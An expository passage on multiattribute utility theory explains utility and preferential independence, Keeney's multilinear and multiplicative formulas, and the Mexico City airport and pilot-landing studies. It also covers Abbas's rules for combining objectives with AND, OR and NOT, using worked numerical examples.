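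The television example fails in only one direction. The television has just two levels, so a lottery over it is simply a probability of getting it, and the person prefers a higher probability at every level of money. The television is therefore utility independent of money, although money is not utility independent of the television. One condition is enough for the interpolation step. If t is 1 with the television and 0 without it, then

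U = (1 − t)·U(money, no television) + t·U(money, television)

The analyst has to assess two utility functions for money instead of one, but the problem still has a structure.

A small violation may not justify the extra work. Keeney suggests in his 1975 survey that the simpler formula may be a good approximation even when the conditions do not hold exactly over the whole range of each attribute. He also suggests dividing the range into regions and fitting a separate formula to each. For a blood bank, an analyst might use one function for ordinary shortages and another for shortages severe enough to change how the hospital operates.

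### The sign of the product term

The coefficient 1 − k₁ − k₂ measures how the value of improving one attribute depends on the other. When outdating is at its worst, eliminating shortage raises utility from 0 to k₁, a gain of k₁. When outdating is at its best, eliminating shortage raises utility from k₂ to 1, a gain of 1 − k₂. The coefficient is the second gain minus the first, (1 − k₂) − k₁.

If the coefficient is positive, success on one objective makes success on the other more valuable, so the objectives are to some extent joint requirements and the person is correlation loving. If it is negative, success on one makes success on the other less valuable, so the objectives are substitutes and the person is correlation averse.

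The formula becomes a product when k₁ and k₂ are both 0, inclusive OR when both are 1, and a weighted sum whenever they add to 1. Most people's constants presumably lie between these extremes, so the analyst need not decide in advance whether the objectives are joined by AND or by OR.

The product term can change which policy is best even when nothing is uncertain. In this invented example, full shelves eliminate shortage but give the worst outdating (u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0), while a moderate stock scores 0.6 on both. For all three decision makers, k₁ is twice k₂.

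| k₁ | k₂ | Coefficient of the product | Utility of full shelves | Utility of moderate stock | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Moderate stock |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Full shelves |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Full shelves |

Knowing that shortage matters twice as much as outdating is therefore not enough to choose a policy. An analyst who asked only about relative importance and used a weighted sum would give all three people the advice in the middle row, which is wrong for the first person.

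### When a sum is enough

A weighted sum requires a stronger condition, additive independence. A person satisfies it if their preferences among lotteries depend only on each attribute's own probability distribution, not on how the attributes vary together. Peter Fishburn proved in 1965 that this condition implies the additive form.

For two attributes, the proof takes one comparison. The first gamble is a coin toss between an outcome (x, y) and the outcome with both attributes at their worst. The second is a coin toss between (x, worst) and (worst, y). Each level of each attribute has the same probability in both gambles, so someone who satisfies additive independence must be indifferent between them. Their expected utilities are therefore equal, and multiplying both by 2 gives

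U(x, y) + U(worst, worst) = U(x, worst) + U(worst, y)

The second term is 0, and the two terms on the right are k₁u₁(x) and k₂u₂(y). So U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂, and setting both attributes to their best levels shows that k₁ + k₂ = 1. If the analyst has already confirmed utility independence in both directions, the analyst needs only one pair of gambles on the four extreme outcomes to check whether U is a sum. Indifference between the gambles means that ½ = ½(k₁ + k₂), so the coefficient of the product is zero.

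Winterfeldt and Fischer, who call the condition marginality, doubt that many people would satisfy it for a car and a sum of money. They compare two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gives either a 1973 Porsche and the larger of two sums or a 1961 Volkswagen and the smaller sum. The second gives either the Porsche and the smaller sum or the Volkswagen and the larger sum. They expect most people to choose the second because it guarantees a fairly good outcome, while the first risks leaving them with only an old and rusty Volkswagen. They present this as obvious rather than as an experimental result. If they are right, the formula for these people needs a negative product term.

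The test has to use gambles, because choices between certain outcomes cannot distinguish a product from a sum. As long as neither utility is zero, taking logarithms turns the product u₁u₂ into the sum log u₁ + log u₂. Winterfeldt and Fischer point out that this preserves the ranking of certain outcomes but not preferences among gambles. For example, a coin toss between products of 1 and 0.01 has an expected value of 0.505, which is better than a certain 0.25. With base-10 logarithms, the coin toss averages −1 and the certain outcome scores about −0.6, so the certain outcome is better.

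### Adding more attributes

The interpolation step works for any number of attributes if each is utility independent of all the others together. The analyst interpolates along the first attribute, then along the second, and so on, until only the corners remain. A corner is an outcome in which every attribute is at its best or worst level. Keeney stated the general result in a 1971 paper. The single-attribute utilities and the utilities of the corners determine the utility function.

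The result is the multilinear form. With three attributes it is

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃

Each of the first three constants is the utility of having one attribute at its best and the other two at their worst. The constant k₁₂ is the utility of having the first two attributes at their best and the third at its worst, minus k₁ and k₂. The last constant is 1 minus the sum of the other six. Each pair of attributes has its own coefficient, so two attributes can be substitutes while either of them forms a joint requirement with the third.

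This flexibility requires the decision maker to make 2ⁿ − 2 judgements for n attributes, because the scale fixes the utilities of only two of the 2ⁿ corners, the worst at 0 and the best at 1.

| Attributes | Corners | Corner values to assess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 64 | 62 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,022 |

The number of constants roughly doubles with each new attribute, and setting each one requires a careful comparison with a gamble. For about four or more attributes, Keeney's 1975 survey recommends simpler formulas, which need only one constant per attribute but require further assumptions about trade-offs.

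### Twenty pilots and forty pairs of landings

Three attributes are still manageable. Yntema and Klem, working at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, wanted a machine that could choose between any two alternatives as a particular person would. In *Telling a computer how to evaluate multidimensional situations* (1965), they tested a method they called "interpolation between corners", and Keeney identifies the resulting formula as multilinear.

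The participants were twenty US Air Force pilots with plenty of experience landing in different conditions. They judged the safety of landings that differed in three ways: the ceiling (the height of the cloud base), from 100 to 5,000 feet; visibility, from a quarter of a mile to five miles; and the fuel that would remain after a normal landing, from 15 to 250 gallons. Yntema and Klem held other relevant factors at a standard level. For each pilot, they assessed three single-attribute functions and the values of the eight corners.

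A multilinear formula suits this problem because the attributes may well interact. Spare fuel lets a pilot abandon an approach and try again, which is probably worth more in fog than on a clear day. Suppose that, with the lowest ceiling, a pilot values the best visibility with the least fuel at 0.4, the worst visibility with the most fuel at 0.2, and the best of both at 0.5. The coefficient for visibility and fuel is then 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.1, so each partly substitutes for the other.

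Yntema and Klem then showed each pilot forty pairs of landing situations, asked which of each pair he preferred, and compared his answers to the formula's choices. They judged the results satisfactory and proposed a statistic called fractional disagreement to measure how well a machine imitates a person's decisions. They also found that the difference between the two calculated values and the amount of conflict between the alternatives (one being better on some dimensions and worse on others) indicated when the machine was likely to be right. They suggested using these signs to decide when to return the choice to the person.

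The conditions in each pair were fixed, so the experiment tested whether the formula could rank definite situations as the pilots did. It did not test utility independence, which concerns lotteries over the attributes. Winterfeldt and Fischer say that almost all the validation studies of that period had the same limitation. They group Yntema and Klem's work with studies in which people's overall judgements and the calculated utilities typically had a correlation in the high 0.80s or low 0.90s.

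They knew of only two experiments that had applied these methods to risky choices, and both used a sum. Winterfeldt studied students' preferences for apartments with 14 attributes. Their rankings of definite apartments were consistent with a sum, but their choices between gambles violated additive independence. The sum still approximated their overall judgements fairly well. Fischer studied ten people's preferences for risky job offers with three attributes. Six showed small but statistically significant departures from a sum, yet additive and non-additive formulas predicted their judgements about equally well, with average correlations in the mid-0.90s.

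These correlations are weaker evidence for the sum than they seem. If two utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, their plain sum and pure product have a correlation of about 0.93. Both formulas rise when either utility rises, so they rank most options similarly. Their rankings differ most for options with one high utility and one low one. For example, the sum ranks an option with utilities of 1 and 0 above one with 0.4 and 0.4, by 1 to 0.8, but the product ranks it below, by 0 to 0.16.

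## Mexico City's airport and the constant that sets how six objectives interact

In 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. A 1970 master plan had proposed a new international airport at Zumpango, north of the city. Three American consultants, Richard de Neufville, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, helped the ministry compare the options. They spent a total of 50 working days on the project (Keeney and Raiffa 1993, *Airport Development for Mexico City*).

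The strategies differed on six attributes. The multilinear form that Yntema and Klem used for the pilots would have required 62 corner values. Keeney had found conditions under which six constants are enough, and the airport was an early application of his result.

### The study and its recommendation

*A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) describes the aim as finding the most "effective" strategy, where the six attributes define effectiveness. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Sicherman, 1975) lists how the analysts measured those attributes.

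| Attribute | Measure |
|---|---|
| Cost | Total cost in millions of pesos |
| Capacity | Aircraft operations per hour |
| Access time | Minutes to and from the airport |
| Safety | People killed or seriously injured per aircraft accident |
| Displacement | People displaced by airport development |
| Noise | People exposed to a high noise level |

These definitions already contain some judgements. The safety measure, for example, covers how bad an accident would be but not how often accidents happen.

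A strategy specified which airport would handle each type of flight, such as domestic, international and military, and the analysts considered capacity in 1975, 1985 and 1995. Even with only three types of flight, two sites and three dates, there would be 2⁹ = 512 strategies, too many to compare by intuition. The analysts assessed a utility function for Mexico's Director of Airports and a probability distribution for each attribute under each strategy. To simplify the calculations, they assumed that the attributes varied independently.

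They then built another model of how the government should proceed, which Keeney says included less tangible factors, such as political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change the policy later. Raiffa recommended improving the existing airport before making a huge and irrevocable commitment to Zumpango. Keeney reports that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear. The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, and local opposition then prevented construction. The six-attribute formula was therefore only one part of the advice, and we cannot judge from later events whether it represented the director's preferences well.

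### Preferential independence and Keeney's theorem

Keeney's theorem combines utility independence with a condition on trade-offs called preferential independence. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if preferences among combinations of the two do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Suppose the director would pay at most 100 million pesos to shorten the journey to the airport by ten minutes. Under preferential independence, that amount must be the same whether the airport is quiet or noisy, and whether it displaces many people or few. The condition concerns only outcomes that are known for sure, so an analyst can test it without asking about gambles.

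Preferential independence can fail for good reasons. If a neighbourhood is going to be unbearably noisy, its residents may lose less by being moved. The amount worth paying to avoid displacing a thousand people would then depend on the noise level, so cost and displacement would not be preferentially independent of the other attributes.

The theorem applies to three or more attributes. The analyst chooses one of them, such as cost, and checks that it is utility independent of all the others. The analyst also checks that cost paired with each other attribute is preferentially independent of those that remain. If all these conditions hold, the utility function is either a weighted sum,

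U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

or Keeney's multiplicative form,

1 + kU = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂) … (1 + k·kₙuₙ)

where k is the interaction constant and is not zero. The single-attribute utilities uᵢ and the scaling constants kᵢ have the same meaning as in the blood bank study.

For the airport, this means checking five pairs of attributes for preferential independence and one attribute for utility independence. Keeney proved the result in his 1974 paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, which notes that the number of assumptions equals the number of attributes. Each assumption involves either a trade-off between two attributes or a lottery over one, so decision makers should be able to judge whether it holds.

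The interaction constant requires no further judgement. When every attribute is at its best level, U and all the single-attribute utilities are 1, which gives

1 + k = (1 + k·k₁)(1 + k·k₂) … (1 + k·kₙ)

The scaling constants therefore determine k.

### Why one interaction constant is enough

Three attributes are enough to show what preferential independence contributes. Suppose that the first attribute is utility independent of the other two, and that the other two, taken together, are utility independent of the first. The blood bank formula then applies, with the second and third attributes in place of a single one. If V is the overall utility when the first attribute is at its worst, the formula is

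U = k₁u₁ + V + k·k₁u₁V

Multiplying by k and adding 1 gives

1 + kU = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + kV)

If the second and third attributes are also utility independent of each other, V has the same form, but with an interaction constant of its own, c:

V = k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + c·k₂k₃u₂u₃

Now fix the third attribute and consider trade-offs between the first two. Collecting the terms that contain u₂ gives

1 + kV = (1 + k·k₃u₃) + k·k₂u₂(1 + c·k₃u₃)

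How strongly u₂ affects this factor, relative to the part without u₂, depends on the ratio (1 + c·k₃u₃)/(1 + k·k₃u₃). Unless c equals k, this ratio changes with u₃, so the rate at which the person trades the first attribute for the second would depend on the third. Preferential independence rules this out, so c must equal k. The factor 1 + kV then splits into (1 + k·k₂u₂)(1 + k·k₃u₃), which completes the multiplicative form.

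The saving in questions comes at a price. Expanding the formula for three attributes gives

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k(k₁k₂u₁u₂ + k₁k₃u₁u₃ + k₂k₃u₂u₃) + k²k₁k₂k₃u₁u₂u₃

In the multilinear form, each pair had its own coefficient. Here, the coefficient of every pair is k·kᵢ·kⱼ, and since the scaling constants kᵢ and kⱼ are positive, the coefficients all have the same sign as k. So either every pair of attributes are substitutes, or every pair are joint requirements. The formula can't represent a person for whom cost and noise are substitutes but capacity and access time are joint requirements.

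Keeney and Sicherman's remedy is nesting, which treats several attributes as one and gives that group its own multiplicative formula inside the larger one. In the three-attribute example, nesting lets c differ from k, so the trade-off between two attributes can depend on the third. The airport study nested capacity, combining the figures for 1975, 1985 and 1995 into a single utility. It therefore had eight single measures and nine scaling constants, six in the outer formula and three in the inner one.

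### How to elicit the scaling constants

Keeney and Sicherman describe a lottery question that gives each constant directly. For capacity, the director would compare two options:

- an airport that certainly has the best capacity but the worst level of the other five attributes;
- a lottery that gives the best level of all six attributes with probability p, and the worst level of all six otherwise.

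The constant for capacity is the utility of the certain airport, which equals the probability at which the two options are equally attractive. Six such questions give all six constants.

The arithmetic is easy, but the question is hard to answer. The director must imagine an airport with excellent capacity that is as expensive, remote, dangerous, disruptive and noisy as any strategy could make it, then compare it with a gamble in which all six attributes change at once. Keeney and Sicherman say that analysts used such extreme cases to keep the equations simple enough to solve by hand, which meant asking people harder questions than the theory needs.

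A trade-off question involves only two attributes and no gamble. Suppose that, with the other four attributes fixed, the director is indifferent between the best cost with the worst capacity and the worst cost with a capacity whose single-attribute utility is 0.8. Then k₁ = 0.8k₂, where k₁ is the constant for cost and k₂ is the constant for capacity. Analysts commonly found the largest constant with a lottery question and the others with trade-off questions. The airport analysts instead used lottery questions for all the constants and trade-off questions to check them.

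Both questions refer to the best and worst levels of each attribute, so a scaling constant measures the value of moving from the worst level under consideration to the best, not the attribute's importance in general. If the analysts dropped the most expensive strategies from the study, the range of costs would shrink, and the constant for cost would have to fall.

Businesses can easily overlook the ranges of their attributes when they choose weights. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde weighted twelve objectives in 1972 and combined them in a sum. Among the shortcomings he lists is that the planners didn't explicitly consider each attribute's range when choosing the weights. For example, a weight of 0.12 for retained earnings has no definite meaning until someone specifies the range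 of possible earnings, in this case 0 to 8% of fees.

### Solving for the interaction constant

The constants attributed to the airport study are 0.48 for cost, 0.60 for capacity, 0.10 for access time, 0.35 for safety, and 0.18 each for displacement and noise. They are used here as a worked example, and the results below are calculated from them. Because they add to 1.89 instead of 1, the utility function can't be a weighted sum.

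The equation for k is

1 + k = (1 + 0.48k)(1 + 0.60k)(1 + 0.10k)(1 + 0.35k)(1 + 0.18k)²

Setting k to 0 always solves the equation, since both sides are then 1, but the multiplicative form requires another solution. According to Keeney and Sicherman, that k lies between −1 and 0 if the scaling constants add to more than 1, and is positive if they add to less than 1. Here k must be negative, and trying a few values is enough to find it.

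| Trial value of k | Left side, 1 + k | Right side, the product |
|---|---|---|
| −0.800 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| −0.877 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| −0.900 | 0.100 | 0.114 |

The solution is about −0.88, so the six attributes are substitutes for one another. Raising capacity from worst to best adds 0.60 to the overall utility when the other five attributes are at their worst, but only about 0.16 when they are at their best.

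The attributes are substitutes in the sense that success on one reduces the value of success on another, even though a quiet airport cannot replace an extra runway. A director with these constants is correlation averse, which means the director wants above all to avoid an airport that fails on everything, and gains less from each further success.

The negative sign could also come from error in the director's answers to the lottery questions. The six constants add to 1.89, whereas those of a weighted sum add to 1, so the excess is about 0.15 per attribute. If the answers were too high by that much on average, the true constants would add to 1 and there would be no interaction. An error of this size seems possible, because each question involves comparing an airport that is terrible on five attributes with a gamble over all six.

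The trade-off questions might not have revealed it. They test only the ratios between constants, such as 0.48 to 0.60, which stay the same if every answer is too high by the same proportion. The director could have overstated all six constants by 89% and still have passed this test. The sum of the constants, which determines the sign of k, depended on the lottery questions.

Keeney and Sicherman's computer program, written after the study, could calculate the total in another way. Once the ratios of the constants are known, the user enters one more pair of equally attractive outcomes, which need not include an attribute at its worst level. Suppose two attributes have equal constants, and someone is indifferent between a utility of 0.5 on both and a utility of 1 on one with 0.19 on the other. Under a weighted sum, a utility of 1 on one and 0 on the other would match 0.5 on both. This person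 needs 0.19 rather than 0 on the second attribute, so the attributes are complements, and solving the formula gives constants of about 0.2 each.

This works without a new gamble because the single-attribute utilities already come from gambles. Keeney and Sicherman suggest comparing the total from this method with the total from the lottery questions. For the airport, this comparison would have helped show whether the negative k reflected a real preference or resulted from difficult questions.

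### From inclusive OR to a pure product

Keeney's multiplicative form includes the operations in the truth table as special or limiting cases. One table can show the whole range for two attributes with equal constants. Its last two columns give the overall utility of achieving one objective fully and the other not at all, and of achieving each to a degree of 0.5.

| Formula | k₁ and k₂ | k | One in full | Half of each |
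|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive OR | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Partial substitutes | 0.8 | −0.94 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partial joint requirements | 0.2 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Pure product | Approaching 0 | Growing without bound | 0 | 0.25 |

Setting k to −1 and every scaling constant to 1 gives inclusive OR, 1 − U = (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂) … (1 − uₙ), which extends the earlier two-condition formula to n conditions. The theorem covers only constants below 1 and values of k above −1, so inclusive OR lies on the boundary of the family.

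The pure product lies on the opposite edge. Write Kᵢ for k·kᵢ. Since 1 + k is the product of the terms 1 + Kᵢ, the multiplicative form becomes

U = [(1 + K₁u₁)(1 + K₂u₂) … (1 + Kₙuₙ) − 1] / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂) … (1 + Kₙ) − 1]

As every Kᵢ grows without bound, each 1 becomes negligible beside the terms that contain Kᵢ. The constants then cancel between the top and bottom, leaving the product u₁u₂ … uₙ. In the row with k = 15, each Kᵢ is only 15 × 0.2 = 3, so the formula is not yet close to a pure product.

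The size of k is a poor guide to how strongly the attributes interact. When both scaling constants are 0.2, k is 15 and the coefficient of u₁u₂ is 15 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. When both are 0.8, k is about −0.94 and the coefficient is −0.94 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about −0.6. The interactions are equally strong in opposite directions. Since k cannot fall below −1 but has no upper limit, it is best read together with the scaling constants.

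As with the blood bank policies, changing the sum of the constants can change which option is best, even if their ratio stays the same. For example, a person with constants of 0.2 prefers achieving half of each objective to achieving one in full, while a person with constants of 0.8 prefers the reverse.

The ratio matters too, because the expanded formula contains the separate terms k₁u₁, k₂u₂ and so on. In the airport example, a strategy with the best capacity and the worst level of everything else has a utility of 0.60, and one with the best cost and the worst of everything else has 0.48. Swapping the two constants would reverse the ranking of these strategies. A pure product gives both strategies zero, and multiplying its factors by constant weights cannot change its ranking.

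### When a weighted sum is close enough

A weighted sum is easier to explain than the multiplicative form and often ranks options similarly. If the six airport utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the multiplicative form with the constants above has a correlation of about 0.98 with a weighted sum that uses those constants divided by 1.89. The correlation between the plain sum and pure product of two utilities is lower, at 0.93, because a pure product is much more extreme than the airport formula.

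Keeney and Sicherman's program starts from a sum with equal constants and straight-line utility functions, so that users can see some results immediately and refine the formula afterwards. They expected that, in some problems, the choice of scaling constants could matter far more than small violations of utility independence. An analyst with limited time may therefore do better asking careful questions about trade-offs than looking for subtle interactions.

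The argument for adding is even stronger when outcomes are certain. Abbas notes that a value function, which only has to rank outcomes correctly, is then sufficient. Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative form into a sum, as it did for the pure product. The terms are log(1 + k·kᵢuᵢ), with the signs reversed if k is negative, and their sum ranks outcomes in the same order as the multiplicative form. So under Keeney's conditions, some sum always ranks outcomes correctly when there is no uncertainty, even if the attributes interact.

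In an early example, Keeney describes J. G. Roche's study of how to divide a small school district's budget between English, science, mathematics and social studies. Roche measured each subject by the percentage of pupils at or above grade level, and assessed the preferences of nine people, including the principal, the superintendent and the school committee. Every pair of subjects was preferentially independent of the others, so he could build an additive value function. Keeney adds that such a function helps considerably in finding a utility function but is not necessarily appropriate when the results are uncertain.

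The sum that correctly ranks outcomes known with certainty adds logarithmically transformed utilities rather than the original ones. With the airport constants, a capacity with a single-attribute utility of 0.5 would contribute only 0.41 times as much to this sum as the best capacity. An analyst who adds the original utilities can therefore choose the wrong strategy even when nothing is uncertain. An example is the choice between a strategy with the best cost and capacity but the worst level of the other four attributes, and one with a utility of 0.6 on all six.

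| Formula | Best cost and capacity only | 0.6 on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Multiplicative form, k = −0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The weighted sum favours the balanced strategy, while the multiplicative form favours the one with two outstanding strengths.

The correlation of 0.98 is a poor guide to such choices because it comes from random options, many of which are better or worse than others on almost everything. Any sensible formula ranks those in the same order. Keeney and Sicherman observe that once an analyst has removed the options that are worse in every respect, gaining on one objective usually means losing on another. The formulas' rankings can differ most on these remaining options. For example, suppose the utilities of two attributes add to 1 for every option on a shortlist. A sum with equal weights gives every option 0.5. The multiplicative form gives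 scores from 0.65 to 0.8 when both constants are 0.8, and scores from 0.2 to 0.35, in the opposite order, when both are 0.2.

Uncertainty can widen the disagreement further. Suppose one strategy has an even chance of the best level on all six attributes or the worst level on all six. Another has an even chance of the best cost, access time and safety with the worst level of the other three, or the reverse. The weighted sum gives both strategies 0.5, just as the plain sum gave the earlier pair of gambles equal scores. The multiplicative form also gives the first strategy 0.5, but it gives the second about 0.74. A director with these constants would therefore consider the second strategy as good as a 74% chance of the best possible airport, while anyone using the weighted sum would give it up for a 51% chance.

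The airport study could not have detected a difference of this kind between its strategies, because it assumed that the attributes varied independently. Under that assumption, the expected utility of a strategy depends only on the average utility of each attribute. The assumption may have been unrealistic, since faster growth in air traffic, for example, could strain capacity and expose more people to noise at the same time. A correlation-averse director would want to know which strategies carried that joint risk.

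### Redefining the objectives

Another way to justify the sum is to change the list of objectives until the interactions disappear. An interaction sometimes arises only because two attributes overlap or one is badly defined. When Keeney and his colleague Keshavan Nair checked Woodward-Clyde's list for preferential independence, one attribute that caused trouble was the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, who were all senior staff. The planning committee dropped it as redundant, because retained earnings already reflected how desirable it was to invest in the firm and pay reflected whether staff could afford to.

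Whether preferential independence holds can also depend on how finely a designer divides an objective. The planners considered splitting basic pay into separate attributes for senior principals, junior staff and candidates for promotion. Keeney gives this as another case where preferential independence did not hold, presumably because what counts as fair pay for one group depends on what the others get. Using a single attribute for pay keeps that interaction out of the overall formula, but someone still has to decide how to combine the groups' pay into that attribute.

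The same approach might have helped with the airport. Displacement and noise both harm people who live nearby, so a single measure of harm to residents could replace both. That measure would include the trade-off between moving people and leaving them in a noisy area. But if a director is desperate to avoid an airport that is both expensive and too small, that preference depends on cost and capacity together. Redefining the attributes cannot remove it unless a new attribute combines cost and capacity, and the analyst would then need a formula to do that.

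## A company that wants profit without lay-offs, and the meanings of NOT

The airport analysts used the director's answers about gambles and trade-offs to determine how the objectives combined. People more often state their aims in words, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Abbas proposed rules for turning such a statement into a utility function in *The Algebra of Utility Inference*, a 2003 paper he labelled a work in progress.

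Abbas contrasts a company that wants motivated employees AND maximum profit AND no lay-offs with one that wants motivated employees AND no lay-offs OR maximum profit. He says that the two statements lead to different utility functions, but he doesn't derive the functions. Deriving them requires rules for AND, OR and NOT that apply to matters of degree, since few companies have employees who are either perfectly motivated or not motivated at all.

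### Two axioms borrowed from probability

Abbas modelled his rules on the work of the physicist Richard Cox, who argued in 1946 that any consistent way of reasoning with degrees of belief must follow the laws of probability.

The axiom for NOT starts from a list of outcomes ranked from worst to best. An outcome's utility measures its distance from the worst outcome, and its complement measures the remaining distance to the best. Abbas requires that either distance determine the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, they add up to 1:

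U(X) + U(NOT X) = 1

The axiom for AND requires that the utility of X and Y together depend only on the utility of X and the utility of Y when X is guaranteed. The order and grouping of the objectives must also make no difference. From these requirements Abbas derives the product rule mentioned earlier:

U(X AND Y) = U(X) × U(Y given X)

The rule for OR then follows from the other two, as it did in the truth table.

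Multiplication is not the only formula that gives the same result however an analyst groups three objectives. The formula xy/(x + y − xy) does too, and it turns 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.67 instead of 0.64. Cox could treat a formula like this as multiplication on a different scale, because degrees of belief have no scale until someone chooses one. Utilities already have a scale, set by gambles, so the argument is weaker for them.

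### Attribute dominance

In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas gives the product rule a firmer basis. He defines an attribute dominance utility function as one that assigns an outcome the lowest possible utility whenever any one attribute is at its worst level. Someone who says "my values are family AND career" has such a function if no success in one could make up for complete failure in the other.

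Suppose there are two attributes and the first is at level x. As the second goes from worst to best, the overall utility rises from 0 to U(x, best). Dividing by U(x, best) puts this range on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives the conditional utility of the second attribute:

U(y given x) = U(x, y) / U(x, best)

Multiplying both sides by U(x, best) gives the product rule, with U(x, best) as the utility of x. The rule therefore follows from the definition of conditional utility, without Cox's argument. Keeney's scaling constants would be useless here, because they measure each attribute's value when the others are at their worst, and that value is always 0.

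An attribute dominance function does not have to be a pure product. In his 2010 tutorial, Abbas describes a cancer patient choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The patient cares about quality of life and about consumption, which ranges up to 1 million dollars, and the worst level of either is as bad as the worst level of both. The patient is averse to risks to quality of life, and more so when consumption is low. Under the example's formula, a quality of life halfway up the scale has a conditional utility of about 0.60 when consumption is 1 million dollars and 0.78 when it is 100,000 dollars.

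The utility of 100,000 dollars with the best quality of life is 0.1. With the same money and a quality of life halfway up the scale, the patient's overall utility is 0.1 × 0.78, or about 0.08. A pure product would use 0.60 instead of 0.78 and give 0.06. In both functions, overall utility is zero if either attribute is at its worst level. The pure product also requires utility independence, which this patient's preferences violate.

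When attribute dominance holds, an analyst who has confirmed utility independence in one direction doesn't need to test the other. Abbas shows that each direction implies the other, unlike in the television example, where the person satisfied the condition in only one direction. If U(y given x) equals U(y) at every level of x, then U(x, y) = U(x)·U(y), and dividing by U(y) shows that U(x given y) equals U(x).

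In *Attribute Dominance Utility*, Abbas and Howard (2005) report that functions of this kind appear in many practical decision analyses. They show that many other utility functions break down into attribute dominance functions, which are easier to assess.

### Working out the company's aims

Suppose that utility independence holds and a plan scores 0.8 for motivation, 0.5 for profit and 0.6 for freedom from lay-offs. These numbers are invented. If the company wants all three, the plan's utility is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

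The company might want either profit or the combination of motivation and no lay-offs. The combination has a utility of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and profit has a utility of 0.5. Inclusive OR gives 0.48 + 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.74, where 0.24 is the utility of having all three.

Abbas's sentence about the second company has no brackets, so it could also mean motivation AND (no lay-offs OR profit). Such a company insists on motivated employees and accepts lay-offs only if they come with profit. The expression in brackets has a utility of 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and multiplying this by the utility of motivation gives 0.64.

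The table compares this plan, which keeps most of the staff, with one that makes deep cuts and scores 0.3 for motivation, 0.9 for profit and 0.1 for freedom from lay-offs.

| Aim | Keep most staff | Make deep cuts | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation AND profit AND no lay-offs | 0.24 | 0.03 | Keep staff |
| (Motivation AND no lay-offs) OR profit | 0.74 | 0.90 | Make cuts |
| Motivation AND (no lay-offs OR profit) | 0.64 | 0.27 | Keep staff |

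Moving the brackets is enough to change the company's choice. With the aim in the middle row, maximum profit gives a utility of 1 whatever happens to the employees. This formula is unsuitable for directors who find that unacceptable, even if the sentence sounded right to them.

Rewording an aim can also cause mistakes. The aim in the last row is logically equivalent to (motivation AND no lay-offs) OR (motivation AND profit). The two pairs have utilities of 0.48 and 0.40. An analyst who treated them as independent would calculate 0.48 + 0.40 − 0.48 × 0.40, or about 0.69, instead of 0.64. Both pairs contain motivation, so the product counts it twice. Subtracting the utility of all three attributes together, 0.24, gives the correct 0.64.

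Under utility independence, a logical statement can supply the corner values of the multilinear form. With three attributes, the analyst sets each of the six corner values to 0 or 1, depending on whether that combination satisfies the company's aim. This takes less work than assessing them, but it only suits people whose corner values are all 0 or 1. If the directors give maximum profit with demoralised staff and mass lay-offs a utility of 0.6, no combination of AND, OR and NOT will represent their preferences.

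Abbas's companion paper deals with these cases by multiplying attribute dominance functions by scaling constants and adding the results. For two utility-independent attributes, this gives the blood bank formula.

### Profit over two years

Some utility functions contain an OR that nobody put there deliberately. Abbas considers a company that cares about its total profit over two years and discounts the second year's profit because it comes later. Let x and y be the two profits, β the discount factor and γ the company's aversion to risk. The utility of each year's profit, when the other year brings nothing, is

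U(x) = 1 − exp(−γx) and U(y) = 1 − exp(−γβy)

The company can get its profit from either year or from both, so Abbas joins the two utilities with inclusive OR. With these exponential functions, the company's attitude to risk does not depend on how much money it already has, so the two years are utility independent. Inclusive OR is 1 minus the product of the complements, which are exp(−γx) and exp(−γβy). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

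U(x OR y) = 1 − exp(−γx)·exp(−γβy) = 1 − exp(−γ(x + βy))

This is the utility of the discounted total, x + βy. Adding the money before applying a risk-averse utility function therefore gives inclusive OR, whereas adding the yearly utilities would give a plain sum.

Suppose profits are in millions of dollars, γ is 1 and β is 0.9. A profit of 1 million in each year has utilities of 0.63 and 0.59. Inclusive OR combines these to give 0.85, but the plain sum gives 1.23, which is more than the utility of an infinite profit. The two formulas nearly agree when γ is very small, because both utilities are then small and their product is negligible.

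The difference affects the company's choices. If we ignore the discount, a guaranteed profit of 1 million in exactly one of the two years has a utility of 0.63. A coin toss that yields either 1 million in both years or nothing in either has an expected utility of 0.43. A company that added its yearly utilities would give both options 0.63 and overlook the risk of two bad years in a row.

In the 2010 tutorial, Abbas writes the same preferences as −exp(−γx)·exp(−γβy) and describes this as a product of two utility functions. It differs from the earlier formula only by a constant of 1, so it leads to the same choices. Each exponential is one year's shortfall, which shrinks as profit rises, and the minus sign makes a smaller product better. A large profit in either year is therefore enough to make the result good, so the product does not act as an AND of the two years' profits.

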